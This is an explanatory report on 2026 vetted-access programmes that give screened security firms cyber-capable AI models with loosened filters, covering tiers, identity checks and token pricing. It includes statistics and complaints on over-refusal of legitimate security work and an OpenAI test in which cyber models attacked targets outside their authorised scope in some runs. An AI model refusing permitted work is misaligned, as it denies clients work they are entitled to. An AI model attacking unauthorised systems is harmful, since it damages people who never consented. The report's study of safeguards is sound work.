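# Pricing and contracting for vetted access to cyber-capable AI models

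## What restricted cyber access is and who sells it

Under restricted cyber access, an AI company lets only vetted clients use a particular model, or a version of a model with fewer safety filters, for computer security work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell it. Their clients include corporate security teams, operators of power grids and hospitals, and firms hired to attack other companies' systems and report the weak points. These clients want a model that can find a flaw in software and prove that an attacker could use it. The provider, meaning the AI company that runs the model, wants some assurance that nobody will use it to attack a system without permission. Their agreement has to set a price, state what the client may do, and specify who can later check what the model produced and how the client used it.

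### One request, two senders

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same skills, and often the same code, serve both defence and attack. An exploit, for example, is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner never intended. A penetration tester, whom a server's owner has hired to break in and report how, could ask a model to "write a working exploit for this published flaw and run it against this server". A criminal could send the same request. Only the tester has signed authorisation, but it is not in the prompt. Milder requests can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might precede a patch or a break-in.

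Providers screen requests with classifiers, automated filters that read prompts and responses and block or flag those that look harmful. A classifier has no access to a tester's signed authorisation, so filters meant to stop criminals also stop testers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. Providers can avoid blocking testers by checking the sender as well as the prompt, then relaxing the filters for that sender's account.

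OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses vary by access level, using a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for code proving the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered harmless help such as a version scanner. On a vetted account, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. When the user then asked for a command to run on a live target, GPT-5.5 refused even on the vetted account. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built the attack tool, and it tried the tool on a local test service.

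OpenAI picked these examples, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. They do show that vetting an account identifies the user but doesn't establish whether the owner of a particular server agreed. OpenAI acknowledges this gap by tying wider access to stronger confidence about which systems people target and whether they have authorisation. Much of the contract language on permitted use, records and audit is meant to fill it.

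This kind of work usually takes multiple steps. A run is one attempt at a task by a model working with tools. The model reads some code, calls a tool such as a scanner, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Providers meter usage in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and count input tokens (what the model reads) separately from output tokens (what it writes). Because the model rereads much of the earlier material at each step, input usually far exceeds output.

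### Two ways of restricting a model

Anthropic restricts cyber access with filters. In June 2026 it launched two products on one underlying model, at the same token price: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When a classifier on Fable detected a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters on Mythos. It reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, but that average includes everybody who uses Fable for spreadsheets and web pages. In Anthropic's own offensive cyber tests, the filters kept Fable from making any progress, and a penetration tester's experience would be much closer to that.

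The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Instead of choosing between two filter settings, Anthropic now loosens the filters by degrees according to the client's access tier. Each tier is a level of permission with its own entry requirements and list of allowed work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns approved clients that the model may still block or refuse some work their tier allows.

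OpenAI loosens filters too, but it also trains separate models, because refusals come both from the filters around a model and from what the model learned in training. It made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol further to refuse less and to do better at specialised work such as chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of how often models respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. Relaxing the filters for a vetted account raised the share of requests Sol completed only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

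OpenAI wrote that test, which measures willingness rather than skill. The skill results in the same announcement are more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. Sol did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, and it used tokens more efficiently. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason at greater length, which costs more for clients who pay by the token. A firm with access to both models has good reason to keep using both.

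The two methods call for different contract wording. If the provider restricts access with filters, it can tighten one client's access without changing the model, so the client needs to know exactly which filters are removed. OpenAI describes the vetted version of Sol inconsistently, saying in one paragraph that its safeguards are "tailored" to defensive work and in another that its guardrails are removed. If the provider trains a separate model, the version matters more. The developer documentation for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* offers an alias, a fixed name that OpenAI points to its latest cyber model, so a client who needs the model to stay the same has to specify the version.

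### How the programmes developed in 2026

On 5 February OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that eased restrictions for security professionals on the basis of identity and trust. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model it held back from general sale. The project also includes more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

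On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that the company could not yet sell such a model to everyone because no developer that it knew of had strong enough safeguards. Within about a week Anthropic judged its new classifiers good enough to release Fable 5. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control rules, and later let it restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.

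OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a wider programme of cyber models and tools, in May (The Hacker News, 2026). On 10 August it split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders general-purpose models with relaxed filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained ones. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older, single-level scheme into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a separate procedure, according to the Korean report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026).

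Over these eight months, the providers went from picking partners to taking applications. A Glasswing launch partner the size of Microsoft could presumably negotiate its terms, but a small testing firm that applies through a web portal accepts the terms offered.

### What is on sale in December 2026

Google now runs a comparable programme, the Fairwind Program, which it announced on 2 September with more than 650 partners and a small, cheap cyber model (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google has since added its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to it without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI released its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red clients on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that the rest of the tier would get it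 over the following weeks.

| Programme | Models | Form of restriction | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Claude Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Filters loosened by tier | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol; early access to GPT-6 Astra for some | Filters relaxed | Organisations and individuals |
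| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber in stages | Separately trained models | Organisations and individuals |
| Google, Fairwind | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber; Gemini 4 Argon | Specialised model; frontier model without cyber guardrails | Organisations, with governments and essential services first |

Assessments differ on how much better GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, is than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it does better on most cyber tasks. Riley notes that Irregular, an outside security lab that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

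### The parties and what they want

The provider wants revenue from a growing market. Shao cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion this year, nearly double last year's. But the damage from an attack launched from a client's account would far exceed that client's fees, so the provider also wants to monitor how clients use the model and be free to cut them off. Some of the early business is closer to a subsidy than a sale, such as OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

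The client is the vetted organisation or person that signs the contract. It wants fewer refusals, a predictable bill and secrecy. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complain about refusals across the leading models. Secrecy matters because the client's prompts and results may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in other people's systems.

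Clients often use the model on behalf of their own customers, who pay for a test and may never deal with the provider. Anthropic wants to preserve this separation. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that a person who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less danger. Anthropic's programme therefore approves managed services, in which the client's staff operate the model and the customer gets only finished results. The customer wants findings it can act on, and has good reason to ask where the record of its weaknesses ends up.

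Many clients reach the model through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing and offers the provider's models on its platform. AWS's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber on Amazon's Bedrock service from 12 August, for eligible customers only. The host wants to keep its clients' work and spending on its platform, but its systems can limit what the provider is willing to sell there. For example, Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic requires by default, so only organisations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rules can use the programme on it.

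Governments are among the clients. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine in September to defend civilian infrastructure, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. The US government wants defenders to have these tools before attackers do, and wants a say in who counts as a defender. It helps Anthropic review every applicant for Specialized Access and can stop a sale altogether, as the June order showed.

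An outside auditor needs records complete enough to support a conclusion and must be independent of whoever pays the fee. Outsiders already do some checks around these programmes, but these don't show what clients do with the models. Irregular tested what GPT-6 Cyber can do. Independent assessors certify the general security of some applicants, and Anthropic accepts those certificates as evidence.

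### The example firm

The later calculations use an invented penetration-testing firm with 40 testers and 60 engagements a year. An engagement is one paid test for one customer. Each engagement takes 50 runs, and each run uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. An engagement yields an average of 20 candidate findings, which are possible vulnerabilities that the model reports and nobody has confirmed. Two of the 20 become accepted findings, which means they pass the checks named in the contract. All these figures are assumptions, and a real firm should use its own.

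| | Per engagement | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 3,000 |
| Input tokens | 100 million | 6 billion |
| Output tokens | 10 million | 600 million |
| Candidate findings | 20 | 1,200 |
| Accepted findings | 2 | 120 |

Each accepted finding therefore takes 25 runs, or 50 million input and 5 million output tokens, and the firm's staff must reject nine candidates for every one they keep. This acceptance rate of one in ten is the least certain assumption, but it looks cautious. OpenAI's *Daybreak* provides a rough comparison from a project on open-source software, in which 1,885 reported issues had led to 458 patches that maintainers accepted, about one for every four issues. An accepted patch is not the same as an accepted finding, however, and some of those issues may still be waiting for review. If the true rate were one in five, each accepted finding would take half as many tokens.

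The number of runs affects safety as well as cost. To test whether its cyber models attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, OpenAI surrounds a hard task with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Riley reports that, without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. At those rates, the example firm's 3,000 runs a year would produce about 165 violations with the older model and two with the newer one. OpenAI designed the test to provoke violations, so real rates should be lower, and it observed none by GPT-6 Cyber with the instructions in place. Even one violation could mean that a fully vetted client has broken into the system of someone who never agreed to a test.

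## Vetting the client and choosing an access tier

Before loosening any filter, a provider needs to know who is applying and whether their work requires a model that writes exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI both place approved clients in access tiers, and both require more from applicants to tiers that permit more dangerous work. Anthropic tells applicants which certificates it accepts, how many people can use each tier and roughly how long a review should take. OpenAI mostly describes what each tier is for, then decides case by case.

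| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
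| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Not stated | Not stated |

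Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are close equivalents, and most security teams need nothing higher. The upper tiers are for people who attack systems with permission. One test prompt in OpenAI's August announcement asked for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A tester might use such a program to show what a thief could take from a laptop. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request on a Blue account, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it on a Red account.

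A company that runs a power grid belongs in Defense Access if its staff only defend the network. Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier, is for a team that attacks the grid's control systems to test them. That team has to show Anthropic its authorisation and list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. OpenAI has no third tier, but GPT-6 Cyber works rather like one, because a Red client needs separate approval to use it.

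Anthropic offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier and varies the filters. At OpenAI the tier also affects which models a client can use with fewer refusals. Blue relaxes the filters on the older GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their ordinary safeguards unless the organisation has Red. OpenAI opened both tiers to individuals in August but now takes Red applications only from organisations, although a few individuals have Red access as exceptions.

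### From application to working account

An organisation applies to Anthropic through an online portal, and only an owner or administrator of its account can submit the form. The choice of account matters because approval doesn't carry over to the organisation's other accounts. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account, which developers use, as separate organisations.

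The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and supplies the evidence required for its tier. It also formally attests that its security controls are in place, whether or not Anthropic checks them. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

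Before approval takes effect, an administrator usually has to assign the tier to a workspace in the Console (a separate area of the account with its own members and settings) and correct any settings that don't meet the tier's requirements. Clients who use a cloud host wait about five more business days for Mythos.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar process. An account owner can apply for Blue directly but has to ask an OpenAI account representative about Red. Persona, an identity-verification company, may email the applicant to verify the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. The relaxed filters are off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

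### What the provider checks and what it takes on trust

Anthropic can confirm much of a testing firm's application for Red Team Access from public records. The firm needs one of these proofs in its own name:

- a listing as an organisation that can assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw
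- a testing accreditation such as CREST or CHECK

Anthropic asks for links to registries and certificate issuers, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A smaller firm without these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. In-house teams need evidence of their own skills and of their employer's security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate.

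This establishes that a real firm does real testing, but provides much less evidence of how safely the firm would run the model. For Red Team Access, a client attests that it controls its staff's devices and the traffic leaving its network, and that it has done background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one company login for all services) and malware protection on managed devices.

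Some of these attested controls could matter more than the verified ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who argued that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Goller has a commercial interest in saying so, since Illumio sells such infrastructure, but the point is fair. A rule on outbound traffic might stop a model that starts attacking the wrong server, but a verified company registration won't.

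Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Oddly, its evidence list for testing firms does not include this confirmation, even though they test other people's systems. These firms still need authorisation, because the tier is defined to cover only authorised testing.

Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again.

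### Hardware keys and short-lived credentials

A criminal who can't pass vetting could try to steal a vetted user's login. OpenAI requires individual account holders to use a hardware security key, a physical device that holds a login secret nobody can copy off it. When a user registers a key, the key sends signed information about which model of key it is, and OpenAI checks that this model qualifies. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI first said the rule would take effect on 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October.

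This is much stronger evidence than a client's statement that it uses secure logins, but it makes access easier to lose. A user whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval and then has to repeat identity verification, with no guarantee of regaining access. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, so registering a spare key makes sense.

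The rules are different for organisations. OpenAI requires them to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. By default, its API (the interface that other software connects to) also accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret string sent with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account until the key expires or is cancelled. For Anthropic's two higher tiers, applicants attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, which implies that keys are allowed. But the Console setup for both tiers requires administrators to turn API keys off, and a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

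The stricter rule applies to work in the Console because the software enforces it. The seven-day promise may refer to keys the organisation uses elsewhere, though Anthropic doesn't explain this. A client should plan to run its restricted work without API keys and replace any keys it uses elsewhere every seven days, since it will have attested to doing so.

Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. The client's own systems confirm the identity of the connecting program, which then receives a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived secret to steal.

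Defense Access moves close to this standard on 15 December 2026. Until then, it accepts any form of multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) and API keys that expire within seven days. After the change, it requires a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that won't respond to a fake login page, and Console workspaces with the tier can't use API keys. A client whose overnight scans still log in with an API key should change them before that date.

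### What the example firm would need

The example firm sells penetration tests, so it needs Red Team Access. Defense Access would let it confirm a vulnerability but doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development. If a customer that runs an electricity grid wants its control systems attacked, the firm would need Specialized Access for that engagement. No tier covers denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by overloading it, so the firm can't use the model for those even when a customer asks.

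The firm's easiest proof would be an accreditation such as CREST. A CVE credit may be hard to get even with 120 accepted findings a year, because many of those will be faults in individual customers' private setups, which don't normally receive CVE numbers. A credit in an employee's name also may not match the firm's application. The firm could fall back on the route for smaller firms, since its 60 engagements a year should have produced a recent report it can redact. But Anthropic doesn't define "smaller", so a company with 40 testers shouldn't rely on that route.

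| Requirement for Red Team Access | What the firm offers | How Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Administrator's photo ID; company registration details | Identity and business verification |
| Testing credentials | CREST accreditation | Public registry |
| Phishing-resistant login | Hardware keys for all users | Attestation |
| No API keys in the workspace | Workload Identity Federation | Console setting |
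| Controlled devices and network traffic; background checks | Company policy and records | Attestation |
| No more than 75 users | 46 seats | Console count |

The 46 seats cover the 40 testers and an assumed six administrators who do no testing. In the Console, every administrator takes up a seat, even one who never opens the model. The firm has 29 seats to spare, but if it grew to 70 testers with the same six administrators, it would have 76 users, and every workspace would lose access until the firm got back under the limit. With Specialized Access, the six administrators would leave room for only 19 testers. It would be sensible to remove unnecessary administrators before applying.

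The firm can give spare seats only to people on the team it named in its application, and they must meet the tier's security requirements.

Red Team Access initially covers only work on the firm's own systems. All of the firm's engagements are for customers, so it also needs Anthropic's approval to serve them. The target is two weeks for the tier and about one more for customer work, so the firm would wait at least three weeks. A firm with 60 engagements a year would start three or four in that time, and with current delays it should expect to do more than that without the model.

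OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval excludes security services sold to others, so the firm would have to join a separate OpenAI partner programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* invites companies to express interest but doesn't guarantee a place or access to a model.

### Grounds for refusal

In October Anthropic said it might turn an organisation down if its main business isn't cyber defence, if Anthropic can't confirm who it is, or if it doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it asks for. Other reasons Anthropic listed concern people the applicant may not control. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. It also considers the law where the applicant operates, and whether someone could divert the access or force the applicant to give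 it up.

If a government can legally order a firm to hand over a login or run the model on the state's behalf, the firm can't fix the problem by improving its security, and its good intentions don't help much. Anthropic named no countries and set no threshold for a firm's customer mix. If the example firm did 45 of its 60 engagements for a defence ministry, it would presumably count as primarily serving the military, but with five it probably wouldn't. Cases in between require judgement. Anthropic doesn't rule out governments themselves, since government red teams can apply for Red Team Access.

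A later version of Anthropic's programme guidance omits this list. Rejected applicants therefore have less information, although they can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Because the US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, a firm in Germany, for example, needs to satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last criterion could favour a company with thousands of customers over a good small one. Individuals must be at least 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks.

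### Whether providers choose the winners

A security company that is refused access to these models could lose its business if testers who have them find more flaws in less time than testers who don't. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* raised this objection in June, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By August, admission had become something to advertise, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported one security vendor's entry into Anthropic's programme as news in its own right.

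The providers also compete with some of the companies they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, and OpenAI has a rival scanning tool, Codex Security. In July, OpenAI published the tool's code but kept control of access to the scanner itself. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a land grab. In September, *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI would pair its next cyber model with its own security product. OpenAI's current Daybreak plugin includes a component called Red Team that supports authorised security assessments, which is close to what the example firm sells.

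Anthropic's own release dates partly support the objection. On 21 August Anthropic let Claude Security customers run scans on Mythos 5, at normal token rates with no extra fee. The model was still "coming soon" to its partners' products. The Cyber Verification Program didn't include Mythos until 6 October, more than six weeks later. Even then, a vendor that wanted to build a competing scanner on the programme's models could only register its interest. Anthropic has since begun taking applications for such products, but only if they are defensive and their users can't direct the model.

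The delay may be for safety reasons. Anthropic controls every part of Claude Security, so it knows that users can't steer the model directly. It would have to check another company's product before trusting it as much. This is a reasonable argument, but the delay also gives the provider's own product a head start every time a new model is released.

In late October, OpenAI told individual Blue users that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that users feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, replied that users could still opt out of model training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

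The providers' main reply is that they are letting more companies in. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, and Axios put the total at more than 200 companies and governments by June. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's programme had reached thousands of individuals and organisations by May. Google announced its own programme with more than 650 partners.

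Those admitted include direct competitors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names as partners the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps. These partners can use Blue or Red when working for their customers.

These figures are hard to compare, and they leave out refusals. OpenAI's figure, in the thousands, predates its Blue and Red tiers, so it doesn't show how many testing firms have the tier they need. The named partners are mostly large or well known. Anthropic's earliest participants also didn't go through the review that later applicants for Specialized Access face.

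O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while independent maintainers of open-source software have to deal with whatever the tools discover. This is too harsh on the lower tiers, since a maintainer with a paid plan can apply to Anthropic as an individual and should hear back in two days. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy, spread over six months, extends to nonprofits and community banks. The criticism is stronger for the upper tiers, because individuals can't apply for them even with a subsidy.

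The evidence shows that providers control when and how their competitors can use the models, but not that any provider has refused a company access to protect its own products. Outsiders would need refusal figures by type of applicant to judge that. Neither company's application guidance offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. For now, a refused firm's best remedy is to try another provider, which works only as long as providers refuse applicants for different reasons.

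### How long the scarcity lasts

In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that rivals were 6 to 12 months behind. At least one, OpenAI, seems to have caught up sooner. By early August its Astra model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, and Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed its release as a result. GPT-6 Cyber and Google's Gemini 4 Argon have since become available to vetted clients.

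Having more sellers gives a client more choice, but all three companies still screen applicants for their most permissive models, so a newcomer has to pass at least one review. That kind of scarcity would end only if a developer released a comparable model to everyone, or if filters became good enough to distinguish security testers from attackers.

A particular model can stay scarce for a much shorter time. OpenAI says it is working to offer Astra with reduced refusals on Blue, which would give ordinary defenders something that now requires Red. It will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after that model was the permissive option for a small group. A client that pays extra for exclusive access, or commits to one model for several years, could find within months that the model is available on a lower tier or gone.

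## Working out what a task costs at token prices

During 2026, Anthropic's restricted models became cheaper and OpenAI's became more expensive. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 and $40.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists prices of $12.50 and $75 for the model released in August. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, costs $20 and $100, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* and the Korean developer post *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026). The table's prices for OpenAI's general models come from the company's price list, *Flagship models*, as it stood in October.

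| Model | Access | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Restricted | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General; relaxed filters on Blue | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Restricted (Red) | $12.50 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | $10 | $50 |
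| GPT-6 Cyber | Restricted (Red, with separate approval) | $20 | $100 |

The Sol price is a promotion that OpenAI promised only until 21 November. OpenAI has released a newer general model since October. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its most capable general model at $8 and $40, the same prices as Mythos 5.2.

A client's bill can change even if its software doesn't. OpenAI's alias for the latest Red model pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber in the autumn, and OpenAI warns that the alias's price will change with the model it points to. If OpenAI moves it to GPT-6 Cyber, a client using the alias will pay 60% more for input and a third more for output. Naming a specific version in the software prevents this until OpenAI retires that version.

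### Whether clients pay extra for risk

Anthropic and OpenAI clients could pass a review and have their filters loosened without paying more per token. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, although Anthropic vetted the clients for only one of them. On Blue, OpenAI charges vetted clients its ordinary Sol rates for using the model with relaxed filters.

OpenAI charges a premium only on Red. When GPT-5.6-Cyber launched, its output cost 2.5 times the $30 OpenAI then charged on Blue. Park, writing in the trade publication Forkast, saw the premium as a bet on the market value of offensive capability and asked whether it reflected the usefulness of the output or the liability of supplying it.

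The price may have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI gave the cyber model extra training and has far fewer clients to recover that cost from. It may also simply have put its cyber models in an existing price band. The model directory Sulat lists the fast variant of the older GPT-5.5, which answers sooner for more money, at the same $12.50 and $75. GPT-6 Cyber fits the same pattern, since OpenAI's October price list also has GPT-6 Astra at $20 and $100, in what appears to be the table for fast mode.

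Price changes over the year don't match changes in risk very well either. Mythos input became 68% cheaper between Preview and 5.2, while the models got better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. At OpenAI, the promotional price for Sol raised GPT-5.6-Cyber's output price from 2.5 times Sol's to 3.75 times, although the danger of GPT-5.6-Cyber hadn't changed.

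Competition explains at least some of the price movement. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and its mid-range one by 20%, and that cheap Chinese models were adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI may still be charging for risk. Red clients get a different model and also present a greater danger, so the price gap could reflect either or both. Anthropic's single price doesn't show that vetting is cheap, because Anthropic could be spreading the cost over all its customers.

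A surcharge on tokens would be a crude way to charge for vetting or for the risk of misuse. Reviewing an applicant probably costs about the same whether it later spends $500 or $500,000, and one short attack could do more damage than a year of heavy scanning. A fixed application fee would match the cost of vetting better, but OpenAI's price list doesn't include one.

### From tokens to an engagement

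OpenAI publishes the formula for its token charge, and the same arithmetic works for Anthropic's prices. With tokens counted in millions:

**Cost of a run = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)**

Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. Leaving it out for now, one of the example firm's runs on Mythos 5.2 costs 2 × $8 for input plus 0.2 × $40 for output, or $24. An engagement of 50 runs costs $1,200. To get the cost of an accepted finding, the firm divides by the two findings that survive checking:

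**Cost per accepted finding = cost per run × number of runs ÷ accepted findings**

That gives $600, including the cost of the runs that found nothing. The next table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and has the same success rate, with no caching or surcharges.

| Model | One run | One engagement | One accepted finding | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $75 | $3,750 | $1,875 | $225,000 |
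| GPT-6 Cyber | $60 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $180,000 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | $40 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $120,000 |
| Mythos 5 | $30 | $1,500 | $750 | $90,000 |
| Mythos 5.2 | $24 | $1,200 | $600 | $72,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $12 | $600 | $300 | $36,000 |

Sol is in the table because a firm with Red access could use it to find flaws and keep GPT-5.6-Cyber for writing exploits. If the firm did 30 runs on Sol and 20 on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an engagement would cost $1,160, slightly less than on Mythos 5.2. Using GPT-5.6-Cyber for all 50 runs would cost $840 more.

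The cost per finding depends heavily on the acceptance rate. If that rate were one in five instead of one in ten, an accepted finding on Mythos 5.2 would cost $300. If a customer's systems had no flaws the model could find, the firm would still owe $1,200, because under token pricing it pays for every attempt, successful or not. An outcome price would shift that risk to the provider. The figures also exclude the cost of staff to check the candidates, which may be higher than the cost of the model.

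### Caching, long prompts and fast mode

An output token costs five or six times as much as an input token on all of these models, but the firm's runs use ten times as many input tokens as output tokens. Input therefore makes up $16 of the $24 for a run on Mythos 5.2. Much of that input is material the model already processed at an earlier step.

Caching reduces the cost of rereading. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI charges $1.25 per million tokens to read cached input, a tenth of the normal price. Saving text to the cache in the first place costs 1.25 times the normal price, or about $15.63. Suppose that 90% of the input in a run comes from the cache and the rest is new text that OpenAI saves for reuse:

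| Part of the run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 1.8 million | $1.25 | $2.25 |
| New input saved to the cache | 0.2 million | $15.63 | $3.13 |
| Output | 0.2 million | $75 | $15.00 |
| Total | 2.2 million | | $20.38 |

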